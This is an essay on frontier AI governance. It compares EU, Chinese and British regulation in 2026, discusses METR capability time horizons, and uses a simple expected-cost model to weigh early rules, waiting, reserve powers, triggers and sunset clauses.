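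Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal questions, as Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the act applies, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches the public internet might count as real-world testing, even if nobody intended it to.

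The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It has therefore used its power to question the companies but has not yet penalized them. Its capacity is also limited, as the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

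### One amendment in two directions

In July 2026, European legislators amended the AI Act, loosening some rules and tightening others. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* gives December 2, 2026 as the date these bans took effect.

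The Commission had proposed the delay only in November 2025, arguing that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. The amendment took effect six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied, so companies never had to comply with them. A rule that has not yet applied is probably easier to postpone than one that companies have already spent money to follow, because it has few beneficiaries and no staff who depend on it.

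Most of the postponed duties rely on self-certification, so the delay is weak evidence about whether Europe could remove an established permit system. The delay also left the duties for general-purpose models in place. Still, it went from proposal to law in eight months, which is quick for a system that needs both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments to agree.

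### China's filing system

China regulated influential online services long before chatbots appeared. Commercial websites have needed a licence since 2000, and services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people have needed a security assessment since 2018. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, extended that assessment to generative AI. The permit requirement for Chinese chatbots therefore came from older law, as it did for commercial drones in the United States.

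The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had published a stricter draft in April 2023. Officials softened it within three months.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Covered | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in mainland China |
| Accuracy of output | Had to be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to improve it |
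| Training data | Companies had to guarantee its truth and accuracy | Companies must take effective steps to improve its quality |
| Prohibited output | Companies had three months to retrain the model against a repeat | Companies must correct the problem, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | All services for the public | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |

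The last change made less difference than it appears to, because officials treat most public chatbots as able to sway opinion.

In China, a company applies through the regulator's local office and submits its own security assessment, information about its training data and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical standard indicates what officials look for. Reviewers should find at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of sampled questions that it isn't supposed to answer, and no more than 5% of sampled questions that it is supposed to answer. A product that only uses a model already on file goes through a simpler local registration.

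By October 31, 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026*. Four months earlier the totals were 988 and 598, as Yicai reported in *988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by June 30* (2026). The system evidently doesn't keep many products off the market, although these totals omit submissions that officials refused or companies abandoned.

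### Whether filing is permission

The procedure is in practice a permit requirement, although its Chinese name means "filing" rather than "licensing". If officials don't respond, a company can't lawfully open its chatbot to the public. Baidu began limited trials of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on August 31, once it had clearance.

Even extending an AI service to new devices can involve a filing in China. In November 2026, Apple's AI service completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *133 New Generative AI Services Completed Filing in September and October* (2026). Apple had offered the service on those devices in the United States since October 2024. The delay may also reflect Apple's search for Chinese partners.

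The permission covers only the service, not the underlying model. A Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. The measures also don't clearly treat publishing a model's weights as offering a service, and Chinese developers regularly publish theirs. Anyone who uses those weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public has to file, but someone using them in Brazil does not. China's permit system therefore leaves out dangerous internal use and irreversible release, two of the situations that most worry people about frontier AI.

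It also mainly addresses a different problem. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", and much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content. A weak chatbot may get as much scrutiny as a model that can find unknown software flaws.

Officials have added rules since 2023 without replacing the measures, which are still officially interim. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law added a general provision on AI from January 2026. In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, and its latest filings include one such service. They also include three services that run on the phone, so companies can't avoid the filing requirement by keeping a model off their servers.

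### Britain's missing bill

Britain began without an AI statute. A white paper in March 2023 set out five principles, including safety and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. In November 2023 the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before release. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities, but companies give it access voluntarily and it has no legal power to compel them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

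In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. After Labour won that July's election, its government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". About 20 months later there was neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The May 2026 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, did not mention an AI bill either, as IAPP noted.

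The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the legal position. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but that is not a ban on training. His argument also has little bearing on models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

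In October the British government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it would consider using its pending cyber security bill to deal with AI incidents and loss of control. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in oversight, including the lack of any power to inspect models, require safety evidence before release or halt deployment. If developers had to wait for officials to accept their safety evidence, a duty to provide it would become a permit requirement.

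On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office asks companies to cooperate with the testing institute but does not announce a frontier AI bill.

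Vetoes can't explain why Britain has no such law. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in 2024, and the House of Lords can usually only delay bills. Industry opposition also seems an incomplete explanation. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories thought intervention was needed. Ministers may doubt that a British law would achieve much because most leading developers are American or Chinese, although the EU regulates the same companies by setting conditions for selling in its market.

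### The four questions

| | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the default change? | No, models still need no approval | No, public chatbots have needed clearance from the start | No, models still need no approval |
| Did stringency change? | Rose for models; the 2026 amendment delayed duties for high-risk uses | Fell between the draft and the final measures, then rose | Hardly, in law |
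| Did the authority change? | The Commission's AI Office gained power over models | Still the internet regulator | Still existing regulators, with a testing institute that has no legal powers |
| What caused the change, and how long did it take? | ChatGPT arrived while a bill was pending; under three years to the first model duties | Officials extended older rules; under nine months after ChatGPT's release | A promised bill had not appeared after more than two years |

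All three starting statuses have held, but this is almost no evidence of lock-in. If each independently had a 2% chance of changing per year, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that none would change in three years would be $0.98^9$, or about 83%.

China has long licensed online publishing, which is also a good reason to expect its AI permits to last, whatever its first rule for chatbots had been. Collier and Munck warn about earlier conditions of this kind. The permissive default in Europe and Britain could similarly come from their general legal tradition rather than from anything officials decided about AI.

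Britain and the EU are easier to compare because they have similar legal traditions on speech and Britain helped write EU law until 2020. They share a default but differ greatly in how strict they are, partly because of timing. EU legislators could add model rules to an existing bill, while Britain had only a white paper. This is a weak form of path dependence, because the British government could still introduce a bill whenever it wanted.

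### Signs of convergence

The incidents of summer 2026 are the nearest thing frontier AI has had to a shared disaster, because they alarmed several governments at once. None of the three changed its default for models in response. The EU and Britain used the powers they already had. The AI Office could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, while British ministers could only ask for cooperation and start work on new measures. So far the incidents have widened the gap in practical oversight between the two, although new British law might close it.

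There is more agreement about what developers should do. European law, the California and New York laws and Burnham's principles all favour being open about risks and reporting serious incidents. A British bill would probably contain similar duties. That would bring the rules closer in strictness, but only China would still require clearance for services offered to the public.

Companies' release decisions can also obscure the differences between jurisdictions or make them clearer. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks until it had made changes. That July, Anthropic opened its Claude chatbot to the public in the United States and Britain, but not in the EU until May 2024. Meta withheld some image-handling models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. All of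 this happened before the AI Act's duties for AI models took effect, so these cases aren't evidence of how burdensome those duties are, though privacy law and uncertainty evidently affected availability.

If developers respond to European rules by withholding models, legislators will face pressure to loosen the rules. If developers instead use the same safety procedures everywhere, Britain will get some of the benefit without passing a law. Arizona benefited in this way when California's permit decisions led Cruise and Waymo to change their services elsewhere. Developers can respond in either way with models that stay on their servers. The most permissive country matters more for downloadable models, because once a developer publishes the weights there, people elsewhere can copy them.

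## When general-purpose AI can be brought under oversight

A legislature can replace a permissive default whenever it has the votes, but the new rule will work only if officials can find the people it covers and make them comply. In the earlier histories, several practical conditions helped officials do this. Frontier AI meets most of those conditions while a model stays on its developer's servers, but fewer once the developer publishes the weights.

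| Condition | Where it helped | Models on a company's servers | Downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Robotaxis, Europe's largest online platforms | Yes | Few developers, but any number of users |
| Physical sites | Reactors, meatpacking plants | Yes, large data centres | For training, much less so for use |
| Traceable goods | The poisonous elixir of 1937 | In effect, since the company can close accounts | No |
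| An agency in place | Medicines, drones, vehicles | In the EU; no US agency has general authority | The same |
| Visible harm | Medicines, steamboats | Some incidents, no disaster | Harder to trace to a particular model |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. That is few enough that a regulator could know each firm individually.

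Seven histories can't show which of these conditions is essential, but they suggest that some aren't. The FAA registered hundreds of thousands of drone owners, so oversight doesn't require a small number of firms. California and Texas introduced vehicle permits without waiting for a disaster. An existing agency seems more important, because one was already in place when the rules for medicines and for vehicles in Texas changed late. The first steamboat inspectors had no such agency behind them and had only vague standards to apply.

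It is also the condition a government can do most about in advance. Officials can hire and train people, but they can't decide how many companies will build frontier models or when an accident will happen.

### Where the analogies fit

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concludes that parts of nuclear governance could work if dangerous AI needs huge resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most of its governance to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to build, he suggests an approach closer to the one used for genetic engineering, where scientists and public institutions agreed on norms.

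The US government used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption, but it couldn't stop people from sharing the algorithms and software, and free-speech protections made the controls legally doubtful. Because of this history, Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any system that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. This may be too pessimistic for the largest models, which need expensive server chips, whereas an encryption program could run on an ordinary home computer. But this hardware barrier shrinks as chips improve and developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

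The same model can also move from one of Vermeer's scenarios to another. The nuclear comparison is reasonable while a company is training the model in a large data centre, but encryption is the closer match once the company publishes the weights.

Norms among researchers have limits too. Scientists respected the 1974 pause on gene splicing, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist claimed to have created the first babies from edited embryos, despite his government's rules and earlier calls for a moratorium. Vermeer notes that gene editing involved more participants, more money and harder ethical disagreements than the earlier gene splicing. AI is more like gene editing than like gene splicing in 1974. A 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments had little effect, and even many of its signers ignored it.

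*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many acknowledge that the analogy fits poorly. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international institutions do. No event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

Some of these works respond by treating advanced chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Chips are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain, so a government can restrict them without inspecting anyone's code. But they aren't radioactive, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium. Published model weights also have no nuclear counterpart because, unlike a stolen bomb, they can be copied any number of times.

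### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June 2026 only because it had not published the weights. An authority that wants to stop a dangerous downloadable model has to act before release. Afterwards, it can still punish misuse, restrict chips or protect likely targets, for instance by fixing software flaws the model could find. These measures may be enough for many models, and most downloadable models are probably not dangerous enough to need a permit.

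The harder problem is that a model's abilities can grow after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that these abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power people use to run it. A reviewer could correctly judge a model harmless, and a year later users could connect it to tools that make it dangerous.

Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them. Winter and Bullock (2026) observe in *Radical Optionality* that a government can't keep control of a system if foreign adversaries can take its weights. Protecting the weights should therefore appeal even to people who want to postpone every other rule.

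Control over hosted models may also become less useful over time. Suppose downloadable models match a hosted model's hacking ability after six months. Restricting the hosted model then gives everyone six months to repair vulnerable software, but it doesn't remove the danger permanently.

### How much time there is

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised, and the tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

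Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. The FAA's rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still unfinished 16 months after the agency proposed it, long enough for AI horizons to grow about 22-fold.

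METR's time horizon trend seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) adds that the same proportional increase is not always equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

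Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If practical ability grew as fast as METR's measure, legislators would gain only about 18 months from a 33-fold gap. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would give them more time.

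AI also does worse at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

The strongest reason to think little time remains for oversight is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. They now expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, a law that takes two years to pass would come after that point.

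Forecasts like these can change within weeks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, a new model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours had made this forecast look much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it suggests her January forecast was quite good. If lawmakers tie a rule to a forecast date, that date will probably look wrong several times before it arrives.

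### The case for acting early

People who want rules now can accept all this uncertainty. They mainly argue that governments lose power over a technology as it becomes entrenched, which is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. The early permits for gene splicing and for autonomous vehicles in California give this argument some support.

Political opportunities can also be short. Hatz describes research on how governments seriously considered international control of nuclear materials between 1944 and 1951. The shock of the atomic bomb had made such ideas respectable, but the Cold War and domestic politics soon ended the discussion. She also cites Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that a leading AI laboratory couldn't rely on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it finished its safety work at the last minute.

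The best reply is that early rules often address the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to control home taping but soon became mostly obsolete because of the personal computer.

The EU's AI Act, however, supports starting early. Its first draft did not cover general-purpose models, but legislators could add them because they already had a draft to amend. It may therefore be easier to correct an early law that has the wrong target than to start from nothing, at least while the law is still a draft.

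### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, argues that waiting has an "option value" because regulators can watch how people use AI and write a more precise rule later. If they act too soon, they may make "targeting errors", prohibiting useful activities and missing harmful ones. ICLE cites Thierer's work on telecommunications, which describes how detailed rules delayed digital networks and mobile phones.

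Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the law of fraud, injury and contract can already deal with most of what AI does, and that courts can adapt it case by case. He thinks new statutes tend to favour large companies, which have the most influence over how legislators write them. He points to a Mississippi law that requires social media companies to check users' ages. Bluesky, a small network, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another, said it didn't have the means to comply.

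Mittelsteadt (2024) argues in *Shaping the AI Revolution* that officials can't learn what AI's dangers are unless people use it widely, because laboratory tests can't show that a model is free of risk.

But waiting preserves options only if officials can still act later. That is plausible for a model that runs on a company's servers, but much less so for one that anyone can download. Lawsuits also work only if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it. The damage from an AI catastrophe, like that from a reactor accident, could exceed what the company could pay.

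Besides waiting, ICLE wants Congress to block state laws on how companies design, develop and train AI models. That would also be an early decision made with little evidence, and it could be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock make this point about the failed 2025 moratorium on state rules. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so the moratorium might have kept states from acting for years with no federal law to replace theirs.

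### The case for preparing

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well. They propose requiring reports on frontier models, protecting whistleblowers, improving security at laboratories, expanding government testing and hiring many experts. They expect hiring and setting up secure ways to share information to take years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious may be too late.

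The burden on companies could be small. Winter and Bullock say the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. Winter and Bullock would accept almost any amount, because they think even a 5% chance of helping with a transition this large would justify it. That argument could justify nearly any programme, so it is little help in choosing between programmes.

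Some people who oppose early rules already support parts of this approach. Mittelsteadt wants agencies to have more money, staff and technical tools, although he would regulate harmful conduct instead of models. He also points out that when a 2020 executive order told federal agencies to plan how they would use their existing powers over AI, only 12% did so, which suggests that instructions alone may not achieve much.

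Voluntary cooperation between companies and evaluators also has limits. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A confidential report to a government agency would at least let officials see such evidence without revealing it to competitors.

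However, an agency with good information and enough staff might identify a dangerous model and still have to ask Congress for the authority to stop it. A reserve power would fill this gap. The legislature would create it in advance, and officials could use it only if a stated condition was met.

### A simple model of the choice

The disagreement between these positions partly depends on a few quantities that a simple model can separate. Suppose that frontier AI becomes seriously dangerous with probability $p$. Early rules cost $C$ to set up and follow. If the danger never appears, there is a chance $s$ that the unneeded rules stick anyway, with a lasting cost $L$. The expected cost of acting early is

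$$E = C + (1-p)sL.$$

A government that waits pays nothing unless the danger appears. It then suffers harm $D$ before a late rule can arrive. There is a chance $q$ that it can still make a working rule, and if it can't, it suffers a further harm $H$. The expected cost of waiting is

$$W = p\,[D + (1-q)H].$$

The numbers in this example are invented, and the model assumes that early rules prevent the harm completely. Let $C=5$, $p=0.2$, $s=0.6$, $L=20$, $D=20$ and $H=200$. The expected loss from acting early is then $5 + 0.8\times0.6\times20 = 14.6$. The expected loss from waiting is 12 if $q=0.8$ and 20 if $q=0.6$. Waiting is better only if $q$ is above about 0.74, so two people who agree about everything else could disagree about policy because one is slightly more confident in late rules.

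Lock-in is a concern on both sides of this comparison. Thierer and Dickinson worry that $s$ is high, meaning that a bad rule will last. Advocates of early action worry that $q$ is low, because they think the permissive default will last or that dangerous weights will already be public. The table shows the extremes.

| What sticks | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($s=0$, $q=1$) | 5 | 4 |
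| Only unneeded rules ($s=1$, $q=1$) | 21 | 4 |
| Only the lack of rules ($s=0$, $q=0$) | 5 | 44 |
| Both ($s=1$, $q=0$) | 21 | 44 |

What a government does first hardly matters if it can easily be undone later. If every choice locks in, acting early is better here only because $H$ is ten times as large as $L$. Anyone arguing about timing therefore has to show which rules are harder to undo and how much harm each mistake would do, as well as whether first rules lock in.

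$s$ and $q$ can't be estimated from Freitas-Groff's referendum results, and many of the losing campaigns he studied needed more time to succeed than may be available to bring frontier AI under oversight.

Assuming that early rules work is generous. If they prevent the harm only half the time and otherwise leave the country where waiting would have left it, acting early has an expected loss of 20.6 when $q=0.8$ and 24.6 when $q=0.6$. Both are worse than waiting. When $q=0.6$, early rules must work at least 73% of the time to do as well as waiting. ICLE's concern about targeting errors may therefore be a stronger argument against early rules than the fear that they will be hard to change later.

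A reserve power should cost less than a full set of rules because companies don't have to follow restrictions that aren't yet in force. It should also make a late rule more likely to succeed, since the authority and the staff already exist. If it lowered $C$ to 2 and raised $q$ to 0.9, the expected cost would be $2 + 0.2\times(20 + 0.1\times200) = 10$. That is lower than the expected cost of either waiting or acting early under the original numbers, but the advantage depends on the power working as intended.

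### Choosing a trigger

An "if-then" rule takes effect only when a stated event happens. Choosing the event is hard because the easiest things to measure are often poor signs of danger.

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | A number that developers can calculate in advance | Misses capable models that need less training |
| Cost of training | Spares small companies | Falls quickly as methods improve |
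| The developer's total spending | Covers everything a large laboratory does | Misses a cheap or stolen model |
| Results of a capability test | Closest to the actual danger | The test may be unreliable or out of date |
| A serious incident | Hard to dismiss as speculation | Comes after some harm |

Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise computing thresholds using the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Winter and Bullock make a similar complaint about the bill's other condition, a training cost above $100 million. Legislators passed the bill in the summer of 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock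 would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but gives unelected officials more power.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead decide which companies a law covers by something like their yearly spending on AI research. This approach suits an industry with few large developers, and the FRONTIER Act uses a version of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think a law can yet name dangerous properties directly, because experts disagree about what those properties are and how to measure them.

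METR's experience shows how quickly a test can stop working. In May 2026, it warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. If a law had set its trigger at 20 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether a model had reached it.

### Time limits

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. ICLE wants such clauses in future AI regulations, along with regular reviews. In the model, sunset clauses lower $s$. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.2 would reduce the loss from acting early from 14.6 to 8.2, which is less than the loss from waiting in either original case. But if the danger appeared just after the rules expired, the government would have to pass them again under pressure.

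Congress kept renewing the internet tax ban and the nuclear liability limits, both of which industry wanted. It might be less likely to renew a safety duty on AI companies, because the companies would gain from its expiry and the public might not notice. Congress could reduce this risk by letting restrictions expire but keeping the reporting duties, so that officials still know what the companies are building.

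ICLE's favourite precedent is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which for a limited time stopped the FAA from writing safety rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, unless a serious incident occurred. The FAA still had to license each launch to protect everyone else. ICLE credits this policy with reusable rockets and lunar landers, among other things. But the rockets and landers mostly carried no people, so a ban on rules protecting people aboard can't explain much of their success.

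The precedent is also a less encouraging example of waiting for evidence. The original ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has repeatedly extended it, most recently in 2024, when it moved the end date to 2028. In October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its pilots. The ban's exception for serious incidents would have allowed the FAA to restrict the feature or practice responsible, but the agency issued no such rule, and Congress extended the ban the following year. A temporary ban on rules can evidently persist, much as other policies do, when an organised industry supports it.

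### Objections to reserve powers

An unused power might tempt officials to misuse it. Winter and Bullock don't recommend expanding emergency powers for this reason. They point to the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which, in their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. The June 2026 export letter, which came after their essay, shows that declining to create a new power doesn't prevent misuse, because officials may stretch an old one. A narrow power with a deadline and a right to a hearing could be safer for companies, but only if the law also limited the other powers officials could use instead.

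Suppose the model includes a 20% chance that officials use the reserve power unnecessarily and the restriction then stays in place. This raises the expected loss by 3.2, from 10 to 13.2. The power is then slightly worse than waiting if $q$ would have been 0.8 without it, and much better than waiting if $q$ would have been 0.6.

Regulatory capture is another danger. The companies that know most about frontier models will probably help write the criteria for oversight, and they could push for criteria that cover their rivals or cover nobody. Publishing the criteria would help outsiders notice this. An agency with its own experts would also depend less on the companies' advice, which is one reason to hire experts before the agency needs to use its power.

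Finally, the trigger might never fire. The test may be out of date, or officials may find reasons to say that the condition hasn't quite been met. The government then pays for the reserve power and gets nothing from it, so in the model the cost is 2 more than waiting. The outcome could be worse if legislators believe they have dealt with the problem and stop monitoring it. The law could guard against this by using more than one trigger and by requiring officials to publish a reasoned decision whenever an AI model comes close to any of them. Officials could still do nothing, but a court or legislature could challenge their reasons.
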